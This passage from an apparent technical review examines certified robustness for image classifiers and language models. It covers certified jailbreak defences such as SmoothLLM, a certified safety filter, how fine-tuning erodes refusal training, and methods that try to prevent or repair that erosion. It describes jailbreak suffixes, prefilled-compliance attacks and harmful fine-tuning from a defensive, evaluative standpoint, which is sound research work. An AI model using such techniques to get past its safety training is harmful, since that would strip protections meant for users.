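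Other kinds of noise don't help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that when noise is independent and identically distributed across pixel values, the largest per-pixel radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d at a fixed noise level and fixed vote shares. Within a broad family that includes Laplace and uniform noise, Gaussian noise is the best choice up to a constant factor.

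*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, by Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), shows that guaranteeing a fixed per-pixel radius for any classifier requires noise whose variance grows in proportion to d, the number of pixel values, for at least 99% of those values. This holds for every noise distribution, including ones that treat pixels differently. When d is large enough, the noise hides the content of the image. Dividing the L2 radius by √d is therefore close to the best that smoothing can do if it uses only the votes.

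Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 7 × 7 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 32 × 32 image and cuts the noise to a seventh. Noise of 3.5 on the large image could then do as little damage as noise of 0.5 on the small one, and the per-pixel radius would again be about 5/255. This works only if the label doesn't depend on fine detail. In the ImageNet results, accuracy on unaltered photographs dropped to 44% at a noise level of 1, so the classifiers tested were far from tolerating 3.5.

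### Certificates without random sampling

Bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, limits on the activations that the permitted inputs can produce. If the winning label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, the answer cannot change. When the limits are too loose to settle this, a program can split the set of inputs into smaller parts and repeat the calculation on each. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the best tools have converged on this combination. The results are certain, but Brau and colleagues note that a complete check is NP-complete for common networks, so the computation it needs can grow very quickly with network size.

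Developers can also build a network whose scores provably change by at most L times as much as its input, where L is called a Lipschitz constant. If the top score leads the next by m, the L2 radius is at least m/(√2·L). When m and L are both 1, this bound is about 0.71, and computing it takes a single run of the network. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes these networks and randomized smoothing as the current leaders for L2 certificates.

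*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained such networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, and the share of images both correctly classified and certified kept rising with model size. Earlier designs had mostly stayed below 32 million parameters. But the approach needs a special architecture. Attention, the central operation in today's language models, has no simple Lipschitz bound, so *LipNeXt* replaces it with an operation that shifts features between neighbouring positions.

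### A stable answer can be wrong

All these methods certify that the answer stays the same, but they don't certify that it is right. Brau and colleagues note that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, its certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong nearby. A misclassified input can even have a large certified radius, so researchers usually report the share of test inputs that are both correct and certified, as in the ImageNet table.

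That share can still mislead when the true label changes inside the radius. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a classifier of handwritten digits that was correct and certified on 87% of test images, for changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel. They altered digits within that limit so that people would read them differently. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by a program and on only 12% of those altered by hand. It kept its original answers, as the certificates guaranteed, but people now saw different digits.

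This failure occurs inside the region of validity, and choosing another radius doesn't fix it. A small radius excludes many harmless changes, such as a slight shift of the whole digit, while a larger one may include changes that turn a 3 into a 5. A better distance measure would put every image of a 3 closer to other 3s than to any 5. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as classifying the digits, because anyone who had it could label a new image correctly by comparing it with one known example of each digit.

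The problem is less pressing for photographs at present, because their certified radii are small. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one photograph and a hermit crab with a strawberry in another, which took L2 changes of 19 and 22. The largest radius in the ImageNet table is 3. But much smaller changes can alter the correct label in other images. Removing a one-pixel decimal point from a greyscale scan of a prescription is an L2 change of at most 1. If a classifier read the dose as 1.5 with a certified radius of 1.16, it would provably still read 1.5 after the point was removed.

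### What the certificates for language models assume

A small change to text has no natural definition. Text consists of separate tokens, so we cannot add Gaussian noise to a word, as Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. The number of changed characters or tokens is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" to an instruction reverses it, while translating the instruction changes every word but keeps the meaning.

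The paper's own defence shows the model random subsets of a prompt's tokens and takes a vote on whether to refuse. An edited token has no effect on the votes from subsets that leave it out. According to the paper's proof, the method can guarantee the outcome against even one edit only if each subset keeps fewer than half of the editable tokens. A model that sees so few tokens may not understand the request. The paper also reports certificates for subsets that keep 70% of the tokens, but its proof cannot support them.

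SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, defends a language model against jailbreaks that add a special string to a harmful request to get past the model's safety training. It makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes some characters in each. The model answers every copy, a classifier labels each answer as harmful or not, and the user gets an answer that matches the majority label.

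Its certificate assumes that such a string is "k-unstable", meaning it stops working whenever k or more of its characters change. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the added string, and the defence changes 24 characters at random in each copy. At least 6 of those changes fall in the string 97.8% of the time. If k is 6, each copy is therefore harmless with at least that probability, and a vote across the copies makes the overall result more reliable still.

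Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested the assumption in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, using two open models with 7 billion parameters. The success rate of the jailbreaks declined roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but did not reach zero. For one of the models, Llama 2, the fitted curve was

success rate ≈ 0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

so about 1.3% of attempts would succeed however many characters changed. They call the old assumption overly conservative, but assuming a success rate of zero makes the calculated protection too high, not too low.

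Their version allows a jailbreak to succeed with probability at most ε after k or more changes. On the fitted curve, the success rate falls below 5% at k = 6. In the example, each copy then has at least a 0.95 × 97.8%, or 92.9%, chance of being harmless. With ten copies, the formula gives a probability above 99.99% that at least half are harmless.

I would not rely on the 99.99% figure. The formula requires a value of ε that holds for each individual string, but the measured success rate is an average over many strings. That average would be the same if 5% of strings still worked after almost any change and the rest always stopped working. The defence would then fail against that 5% however many copies it used, and would stop only about 95% of attacks.

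Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker cannot adapt to the random changes, and they caution that their fitted curves may not hold for other models or attacks. Jailbreaks in ordinary language tend to still work after more changes than strings of odd characters do, so they need a larger k. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing defences in general theoretically. Both the old and new SmoothLLM certificates depend on how a particular kind of attack behaves, while an image certificate covers every alteration within its radius.

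### A 2026 certificate for a safety filter

A certificate for text can avoid assumptions about the attack if it limits the number of changed tokens. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, certify LLaVA-Guard, a filter that judges whether text and an image are safe together. Separate certificates for the text and the image would not be enough, because an attacker could stay within both limits and still change the joint decision. The method therefore adds noise to both at once. The image gets Gaussian noise, and each token in the part of the prompt where an attacker might add text has a 25% chance of being swapped for a random one.

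The main test used memes that the filter classified as unsafe only when given the text and image together. For the 100 examples where at least one of the compared methods gave a useful certificate, the average certificate covered about three added tokens. With one added token, it also covered image changes up to an L2 size of 3.76. For edits anywhere in the text, the average was only 0.33 tokens. Almost no example had a certificate for five or more added tokens.

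These limits are very small for text, where an attacker can easily add a sentence. They are small partly because, as Delattre and colleagues found, changing one or two tokens is often enough to switch the filter's decision, and no valid certificate can cover a change that switches it.

The guarantee is also weaker than one based on a majority vote. The smoothed filter counts an input as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies, or about one in 22,000, are labeled unsafe. With image noise of 1, an input that has half its noisy copies labeled unsafe gets an image radius of 3.9 under this rule and zero under a majority rule. Much of the certified image radius may therefore come from the low threshold. If an alteration brought the rate down to just above the threshold, the certificate would still hold, but a filter that ran 10,000 copies would have about a 63% chance of getting no unsafe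 labels. Certifying one input took around 500 seconds on a fast processor, so running many more copies for every user would take a lot of computing time.

### When the data shift

A distribution shift doesn't invalidate a certificate, because each certificate applies to a particular input and the theorem makes no assumption about where that input came from. A certificate for a photograph taken in fog is as valid as one for a photograph taken in sunshine. A shift can, however, change the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified, because that share is an average over the test data.

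Suppose a classifier is correct and certified on 80% of clear photographs and 30% of foggy ones. If the proportion of foggy photographs rises from 10% to 50%, the share of all photographs on which the classifier is correct and certified falls from 75% to 55%, although every certificate remains valid. Developers could notice more abstentions or smaller radii without labels, but they would need labels for the new photographs to measure how many answers were correct.

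Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, give a guarantee for a model's average accuracy. They measure the shift with Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change that would turn the old collection of inputs into the new one. KL divergence and total variation distance are unsuitable here. If every photograph becomes slightly brighter, the old and new collections may have no image in common, in which case KL divergence is infinite and total variation distance is 1, however small the change.

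Their classifier adds Gaussian noise to each input once and labels the result. If the Wasserstein distance is at most w, its accuracy changes by at most

erf(w/(2√2·σ)),

where erf is the error function, a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. The proof pairs each old input with a new one so that the average distance between partners is w. For each pair, the chance of a correct answer differs by at most the total variation distance between the two clouds of noisy copies. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound, because the error function bends downwards, so the average of its values is never more than its value at the average distance.

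With σ = 0.5 and a distance of 0.25, accuracy can fall by at most 19.7 percentage points, so a classifier that was right 80% of the time stays right at least 60.3% of the time. At a distance of 1, the bound allows a fall of 68.3 points, so it guarantees no accuracy at all for a classifier that was right 65% of the time.

Like the earlier limits on averages, this one can still permit a large loss in a small group. An average distance of 0.25 could mean that a tenth of the inputs moved by 2.5 and the rest not at all. The formula would then allow accuracy to fall by almost 99 percentage points in that tenth.

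Developers also need to know the distance. When they know which original each altered input came from, they can use the average size of the alterations as an upper limit on that distance. New photographs have no originals, and two pictures of different scenes usually differ by far more than 1 in L2 distance. Even two small samples from the same source could look far apart, so an estimate from samples would often be too large to give a useful bound.

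Kumar and colleagues avoid part of this problem for known transformations. For a change in colour balance, they measure distance by how many times the red, green or blue intensities double or halve. A large change to the pixels can then count as a small distance, so the certificates remain informative. But this works only if the shift consists entirely of the chosen transformation, since any other change counts as infinitely far. They name weather patterns and user preferences as harder cases for future work.

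The theorem also assumes that each input keeps its correct label as it moves, an assumption that failed for the altered digits. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses bound propagation to calculate how sensitive the model's loss is to its input, but still assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) adjusts prediction thresholds for a shift whose size the user has to supply. For the earlier example of a chatbot tested in English and used in Zulu, a developer would first need a measure of distance between conversations under which a small shift leaves the right answer unchanged, and counting changed tokens does not provide one.

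## How far can a model's weights move before its safety training fails?

Certificates for a model's inputs no longer apply once fine-tuning changes its weights, and no theorem establishes how far a chatbot's weights can move before it stops refusing dangerous requests. Researchers therefore test this by changing the weights and counting how often the model still refuses.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, did this with four open chatbots of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They drew a random direction in weight space and rescaled it in each layer to match the length of that layer's weights. They then added α times this direction to the model's weights, so at α = 0.1 every layer moves by 10% of its length. For each α, they gave the model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and recorded the attack success rate, which is the share of requests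 it didn't refuse.

In all four models, the attack success rate stayed near its original level over a range around α = 0 and then jumped almost in a single step. Peng and colleagues called the flat region the safety basin. Scores on exam questions instead peaked at α = 0 and declined gradually on both sides. A developer therefore can't use a small drop in these scores to judge how close the model is to the edge of the basin.

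A score called VISAGE summarizes each basin. The safety margin of a perturbed model is 100 minus its attack success rate in percent, and VISAGE is the average margin over values of α between −0.5 and 0.5 along three random directions. Llama 2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3. After the same fine-tuning on a few harmful examples, the attack success rate was 85.2% for Llama 2 and 89.2% for Vicuna. Llama 2 remained slightly safer, as the scores would predict, but this compares only two models, and both had lost most of their protection. The paper gives Vicuna a score of 77.4 elsewhere, so small differences in VISAGE mean little.

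Peng and colleagues describe the VISAGE score as an average depth and suggest width as a separate measure for future work. Although the score is computed from distances, it doesn't measure the basin's radius, because the average, as defined, leaves out perturbed models with an attack success rate of 100%. If every model inside the basin refused everything and every model outside it refused nothing, a basin that ends at α = 0.1 and one that ends at 0.4 would both score 100.

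The basin also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. Removing the default system prompt lowered one Mistral version's score from 74.1 to 20.8. Any claim about how far the weights can safely move should therefore state which system prompt it assumes.

### The basin is narrower in some directions

Peng and colleagues also plotted safety along the line from the original model to the fine-tuned one, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the path that training takes. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the model out of the basin, but adding an equal number of safe examples kept it inside.

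*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the safe distance depends on the direction in which the weights move. It compared two directions. The alignment direction is the difference in weights between the chat version of a model and the version before safety training, and the harmful direction is the change in weights from fine-tuning on harmful data. The table gives the largest relative movement at which each model stayed safe.

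| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

A guarantee for everything within a radius r has to hold in the worst direction, and random sampling will almost never find that direction in a large model. With 7 billion weights, the cosine between a random direction and any given one is typically about 0.00001. A random step of relative length 0.5 therefore moves the model only about 0.000005 in the harmful direction, 2,000 times less than the limit for Llama 2. Even the best-aligned of a million such steps would move it only about 0.00003. The safe basin can therefore be wide in random directions but very narrow along the path of fine-tuning.

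Yang and colleagues' method, AsFT, penalizes the part of each update that is perpendicular to the alignment direction. They fine-tuned Llama 2 to classify news, using 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. AsFT cut the share of unsafe answers from 17.6% to 4.0% with no loss of accuracy. Averaged over four models, the share fell from 43.1% to 7.6%, and accuracy fell from 88.3% to 87.8%.

These results are better evidence that the penalty works than for the paper's explanation of why. The paper notes that the harmful direction is almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with a cosine of about 0.0006, but so are nearly all directions in a space of billions of dimensions. For the same reason, penalizing all movement perpendicular to one line may mostly limit movement in general. Lisa, another method that limits drift, left 19.7% of answers unsafe across the four models, but it also differs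 from AsFT in other ways. A plain penalty on distance from the starting weights, tuned as carefully as AsFT, would be a better comparison.

### Why harmless fine-tuning should leave safety alone

Springer and colleagues ask why training on harmless data weakens refusals. They start from the approximation introduced earlier, in which a small weight change Δθ lowers the average log-probability of the desired responses by ½·Δθᵀ·F·Δθ. Each eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix F measures how sensitive those responses are to weight changes in one direction. If a few eigenvalues are large and the rest are near zero, safety depends on only a few directions.

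If the update is a step of length η in a random direction, the expected loss is

η²·Tr(F)/(2n),

plus a remainder of order η³. Here n is the number of weights and Tr(F) is the sum of the eigenvalues. Suppose a model has 7 billion weights, and F has 100 eigenvalues of 10,000 and no others. A random step of length 0.01 costs about 0.000000007 nats on average. A step of the same length within the 100 sensitive directions costs 0.5 nats. Almost all of a random step falls in directions that don't matter.

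Real fine-tuning does far more damage than this. Springer and colleagues cite a study in which removing a chosen 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while removing a random 3% had little effect. In another study they cite, refusals dropped sharply within five training steps. One explanation is that the fine-tuning gradient points partly into the sensitive directions from the start. Movement into them then grows in proportion to the training time t, and the loss grows with t². Springer and colleagues concentrate on a less obvious case, in which the gradient initially avoids the sensitive directions almost completely.

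### How curvature bends the path

The alignment instability condition has three parts. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights, H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, and P the projection onto the d most sensitive directions.

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The d largest eigenvalues of F are each at least λ, and all the others add up to at most a small number ε.
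2. **Initial orthogonality.** The gradient has almost no component in the sensitive directions: ‖P·g‖ ≤ ε.
3. **Curvature coupling.** As training moves the weights, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions: ‖F^(1/2)·P·H·g‖ ≥ γ, for some positive γ.

Springer and colleagues study gradient flow, an idealized form of training in which the weights move continuously downhill. After a short time t, the change in the weights is

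−t·g + (t²/2)·H·g + O(t³).

The first term is the initial velocity, which avoids the sensitive directions. The second is an acceleration, which need not.

A model with two weights, x and y, shows the effect. Suppose both weights start at 0, the fine-tuning loss is −x + x·y, and the safety loss is 50·y², so only y affects safety. At first, gradient descent raises x and doesn't change y. Once x is positive, lowering y also reduces the fine-tuning loss, so y begins to fall. After training for time t, x = t and y = −t²/2 to leading order, so the safety loss is about 12.5·t⁴. This is about 0.00125 at t = 0.1 and 0.02 at t = 0.2.

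The general argument has the same two steps. Movement into the sensitive directions, weighted by F^(1/2), is at least

γt²/2 − ε·√λ_max·t − O(t³),

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of F. The safety loss is half the square of this movement, so when the first term dominates, it is at least about γ²t⁴/8. (The main text of the paper has an extra factor of λ, but the proof doesn't, because the definition of γ already includes F.)

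Under this law, doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. Suppose a developer plans 1,000 training steps and checks after 100. A loss of 0.0001 nats would be hard to distinguish from noise, yet it would imply a loss of 1 nat by the end. If the loss grew with t² instead and reached the same final value, it would be 0.01 nats after 100 steps. Fourth-power growth is smooth, but it would look like a sudden failure to someone who checked only occasionally.

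### How much the theorem establishes

The result is local, like the safety guarantee whose failure it describes. It holds up to some time t₀, and the paper gives no way to calculate t₀ for a real model. It also relies on the idealized starting model described earlier, although Springer and colleagues show that a weaker assumption is enough. The safety loss near the starting weights only has to be at least the quadratic estimate minus a multiple of ‖Δθ‖³.

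That cubic remainder causes a problem in the proof. The weights move a distance proportional to t, so the remainder can be as large as a constant times t³. The proof subtracts it from a loss of order t⁴ and concludes that the result still grows as t⁴, but for small t, t³ is much larger than t⁴. If the two constants are equal, the bound is negative until t reaches 1, and a negative lower bound on the loss gives no information. The proof works only if the remainder is smaller than assumed, as in the two-weight example, where it is zero.

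Fourth-power growth is still a reasonable conjecture in the special case where the initial gradient has exactly no first-order effect on the desired responses. Under the idealized assumption, the safety loss is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. In this case, its t² and t³ terms have to vanish, so the loss starts at t⁴ or later. The t⁴ coefficient includes both the curvature of the model's log-probabilities and the effect that γ measures. These could partly cancel, so γ alone doesn't give a lower bound.

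The sensitive directions can also rotate as the weights change. Springer and colleagues say that this rotation changes only constants and lower-order terms, but their appendix subtracts ρt² from the movement, where ρ depends on how fast the directions rotate. The t² term stays positive only if γ is more than 2ρ, though they require only γ > ρ. Nobody has measured either number for a language model, and Springer and colleagues call the curvature calculation needed for γ computationally prohibitive. They describe safety degradation as inevitable under their condition, but nobody knows how often real fine-tuning meets it.

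### The Overlap Score

In their experiments, Springer and colleagues test a simpler quantity, the Overlap Score. It equals Δθᵀ·F·Δθ, where Δθ is the change that fine-tuning made to the weights and F is the Fisher matrix of the original model. The full matrix would be far too large, so they treat each weight matrix separately and compress it to 4,096 random combinations of its entries. They estimate F from 100 safe answers.

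The eigenvalues fell off sharply, as the first part of the condition requires. Some of this concentration comes from the sample size, because an estimate from 100 answers can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096. The steep decline among those 100 is better evidence that this part of the condition holds.

Researchers fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. For each dataset, they trained all the weights in one run and in another used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model, then rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

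| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected Alpaca instructions | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
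| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

The table only partly supports Springer and colleagues' claim that every kind of fine-tuning made the models more harmful and that benign, seemingly benign and harmful data led to distinct levels of harm. Llama was no more harmful after LoRA training on summaries or maths problems, but the same 100 maths problems made Qwen almost as harmful as the bad medical advice did. The effect of fine-tuning therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

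With full fine-tuning, the bad financial and medical advice had Overlap Scores similar to those of the openly harmful answers, while the benign datasets scored much lower. Earlier researchers had selected some Alpaca instructions because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. These instructions made both models much more harmful, but their Overlap Scores weren't clearly higher than those of the benign datasets. According to the paper, this may be due to noise from the compression or the variety of the Alpaca data.

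With LoRA, the score didn't clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues think LoRA may introduce new dominant directions, which would make the original Fisher matrix a poor guide. This is a serious limitation because many developers use LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning.

None of these experiments tests the fourth-power law, because they measure harmfulness only at the end of training, not how it grew. The Overlap Score would also be high if the gradient had pointed into the sensitive directions from the first step, in which case the loss would grow with t². A high score therefore supports the claim that sensitive directions matter, but it isn't evidence that curvature moved the weights into them.

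The paper also presents the score as a way to assess risk in advance, from only the dataset and a precomputed Fisher matrix. But the formula uses the final change in the weights, so the developer has to fine-tune the model first. The score can still flag a model before anyone runs a safety test on it. A developer could try to estimate the score from a short trial run, but the fourth-power law implies that a trial one-tenth as long would show only a ten-thousandth of the final loss.

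### Does safety fail in the last layers?

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, that safety training mostly teaches a model to route its internal recognition of a harmful request to a refusal, and that fine-tuning disrupts this routing near the output. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both as released and after extra safety training that reduced the attack success rate on their main test to zero.

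Sharpness here is the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for each block of weights, calculated from the gradients of refusals. Extra safety training reduced it about a hundredfold across most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions then lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in the output part of the last layer. In a control experiment with science questions in place of refusals, it rose only 1.2-fold there. After the 100 instructions, attack success rates were 60% to 86% for the Llama models and 64% to 72% for the Qwen models.

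Guo and colleagues say that general ability declined much less. This is right for Qwen, which lost 3 to 5 points on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, but the Llama models lost 14 to 16 points, a substantial drop.

They also tested whether the damage comes from a few examples whose gradients conflict with safety. When they used one ranking method to choose the 100 instructions with the least conflict, the attack success rate for Llama was still 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random instructions. With a second method, the low-conflict set did more damage than the random one in one of three cases. Screening out conflicting examples may reduce the damage but doesn't prevent it.

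The two accounts can both be true of one aligned model, even though they seem to disagree about whether its safety is sharp or flat, because they measure different things. The first part of the instability condition concerns how unevenly sensitivity is spread over directions, and Guo and colleagues also find sensitivity concentrated in a few directions. Their hundredfold drop is in its overall size. If sensitivity grows during fine-tuning, a Fisher matrix measured at the start will underestimate the loss, which may be another reason why the Overlap Score sometimes fails.

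It is less clear whether the rise in sharpness causes the failure or is a symptom of it. For a single choice between refusing and complying, the squared gradient of the log-probability of refusing is (1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusing. Training that raised p from 0.9 to 0.99 would shrink this from 0.01 to 0.0001, making the model look a hundred times flatter, and fine-tuning that lowered p would make it look sharper again. Changes in confidence don't explain why the middle layers kept getting flatter, so the concentration in the last layer probably has some other cause.

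Guo and colleagues also offer causal evidence. They copied the internal state after a given layer from the original model into the fine-tuned one, at the point where the answer begins. Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. But that state already carries the effects of every earlier layer, and the model only has to convert it into word probabilities, so copying it would restore the refusal no matter where the damage had occurred. Replacing only the last layer's weights would be a more specific test.

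Ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to zero after the 100-instruction fine-tuning. Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one Llama model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. The models had evidently kept much of what they needed to refuse. This fits the routing account, but it also fits a small movement of the weights along a few sensitive directions, which a little training could undo.

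Developers could compare the accounts by saving the model many times during fine-tuning and recording the log-probability of its refusals. If curvature causes the drop in log-probability, plotting the drop against time on logarithmic axes should give an early slope near 4, whereas a gradient that points into the sensitive directions from the start would give a slope near 2. The saved models would also show whether sharpness in the last layers rises before or after refusals weaken. A repair experiment could then reset the last layers to their original weights in one copy of the model, and in another remove only the part of the update that lies in the initially sensitive directions. If only the first repair restored refusals, that would favour the routing account, and if only the second did, that would favour Springer and colleagues' account.

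Neither paper tested larger models. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA kept the Llama models' attack success rate between 2% and 25% after 100 instructions, but the rate was between 31% and 59% after 5,000. So a method that passes a test on a small dataset may only delay the failure.

### Training for later fine-tuning

A company that releases a model's weights can't control how others fine-tune it. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) therefore tries to make the model robust before that happens. Its method, FRPO, maximizes the lowest average reward among all policies within a KL divergence of ρ from the trained one. This set of policies is defined by their output distributions, as in trust-region methods, so it doesn't depend on how the weights produce them.

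The worst policy in this region multiplies the probability of each response by e^(−r/λ), up to a constant, where r is its reward and λ depends on ρ. For a fixed λ, the training objective for each prompt becomes

−λ·log E[e^(−r/λ)],

minus the usual penalty for departing from the reference policy. A small λ gives low-reward responses more influence. Suppose one policy always gets a reward of 0.9, and another gets 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. Ordinary training treats them as equal. With λ = 0.2, the first still scores 0.9 and the second scores 0.45, because a small change in the second policy could make its failures much more common.

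Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen models for safety with either FRPO or GRPO, the algorithm that FRPO modifies, and then fine-tuned them on general instructions or maths. The FRPO models kept higher refusal rates and learned the maths about as well as the GRPO models. In a test on 48 combinations of data and training settings, FRPO also preserved more of the safety reward, even where fine-tuning had barely moved the model. In separate runs on general instructions, GRPO had the higher safety reward at first, as we would expect from a method that maximizes reward at the starting point, but fell behind as the KL divergence grew.

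The clearest numbers come from a standard mathematics test, on which models trained with GRPO and FRPO each solved 73% of problems. After fine-tuning on computer code, the GRPO model solved 42.3% and the best FRPO model 64.5%, though their coding scores were almost identical. A method that seeks flat regions in weight space, also tried in the safety experiments, did better than GRPO but worse than FRPO.

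Sabbaghi and colleagues' choice of λ = 0.2 worked well in practice, but their theoretical guarantee doesn't cover the fine-tuning they tested. To choose λ, they use the approximation λ = s/√(2ρ), where s is the standard deviation of the reward, about 0.07 in the safety experiments. They take ρ to be between 0.02 and 0.3, the range of KL divergences they measured in most fine-tuning runs, which gives a λ between 0.09 and 0.35. But those divergences are per token, while ρ in the theorem covers the whole response. For a 200-token response, ρ would be between 4 and 60 nats, and the formula would give a λ between about 0.006 and 0.025, far below 0.2. With 60 nats, a policy could also make any response certain if its original probability was at least e^(−60), so a developer would learn very little from the worst-case reward.

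### Restoring safety afterwards

In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) repair models after fine-tuning, and conclude that fine-tuning leaves the structure of safety largely intact. Across six models, the losses on individual harmful texts before and after fine-tuning had correlations between 0.77 and 0.995. For ordinary instructions, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.55. The pattern of loss curvature around Llama 3's weights changed by only 1.5% for harmful text, compared with 20.4% for general text.

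Correlations ignore changes in level and scale. If every harmful text became equally more likely, the correlation would stay at 1 while the model became less safe. It would also stay at 1 if the landscape kept its shape but became 11 times as steep, so their finding doesn't contradict the rise in sharpness that Guo and colleagues report.

The repair raises the model's loss on harmful examples while trying to keep its loss on the new task from rising by more than 0.1. It divides the step in each direction by the curvature of the task loss. If harmful text would become less likely at the same rate in two directions, but the task curvature is 100 in one and 1 in the other, the repair moves 100 times further in the second, because a step of the same size raises the task loss less there. Computing the curvature is feasible because the repair adjusts only the small LoRA matrices, and the method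 hasn't been extended to full fine-tuning.

The table gives the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. SaLoRA is an earlier method meant to keep LoRA updates away from features linked to safety.

| Model version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 25.5% | 24.7% | 21.4% |
| SaLoRA | 8.1% | 3.4% | 0.0% |
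| Curvature-aware repair | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

The loss on the new task was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than with ordinary LoRA. Under an attack that starts the model's answer with a few compliant words, the repair reduced the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 from 78.4% to 63.0%, still above the original model's 47.4%. A developer who tested only plain requests would therefore overestimate how much safety the repair had restored.

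The repair also raised the VISAGE score of Qwen 2.5 from 21.1 to 56.1. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used the score to test a preventive method that trains only on examples with medium-sized gradients. The same Qwen model scored 78.5 before fine-tuning, 57.0 after training on randomly chosen examples from a harmless dataset, and 65.5 after training on the selected ones. Both papers fine-tuned on the same dataset, yet the unprotected model scored 21.1 in the first and 57.0 in the second. They used different training methods, and the later paper adjusts the range of perturbations for each model, so VISAGE scores can be compared only within the same experiment.

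## When does a gradient misstate what a model component does?

Safety researchers want to know which parts of a model produce a refusal or another behaviour, so that they can monitor or repair those parts. The direct way to find out is activation patching, which means replacing one component's activation with its value from another run, recomputing everything after it and measuring how the output changes. The earlier experiment that copied an internal state from an original chatbot into its fine-tuned version was a form of activation patching.

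In a common test, a model has to complete a sentence like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to". The replacement activation comes from a run in which the second "Tom" is changed to "Anna", which reverses the right answer. Let y be a score such as the log-probability of "Anna", a the component's activation in the first run, and a + δ its activation in the second. The component's effect is

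Δ = y(a + δ) − y(a).

Measuring effects directly takes a separate run for each component, so the compute required grows quickly. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Attribution patching estimates each effect as the gradient times the change, ∇y·δ. It estimates the effects of all components at once, using two runs of the model and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients.

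The estimate is exact only for very small changes, and the researcher doesn't choose how large δ is. The two prompts determine it.

To find the error, consider moving the activation in a straight line from a to a + δ. Attribution patching uses only the slope of y at the start of this line. By Taylor's theorem,

Δ − ∇y·δ = ½·δᵀHδ + remainder,

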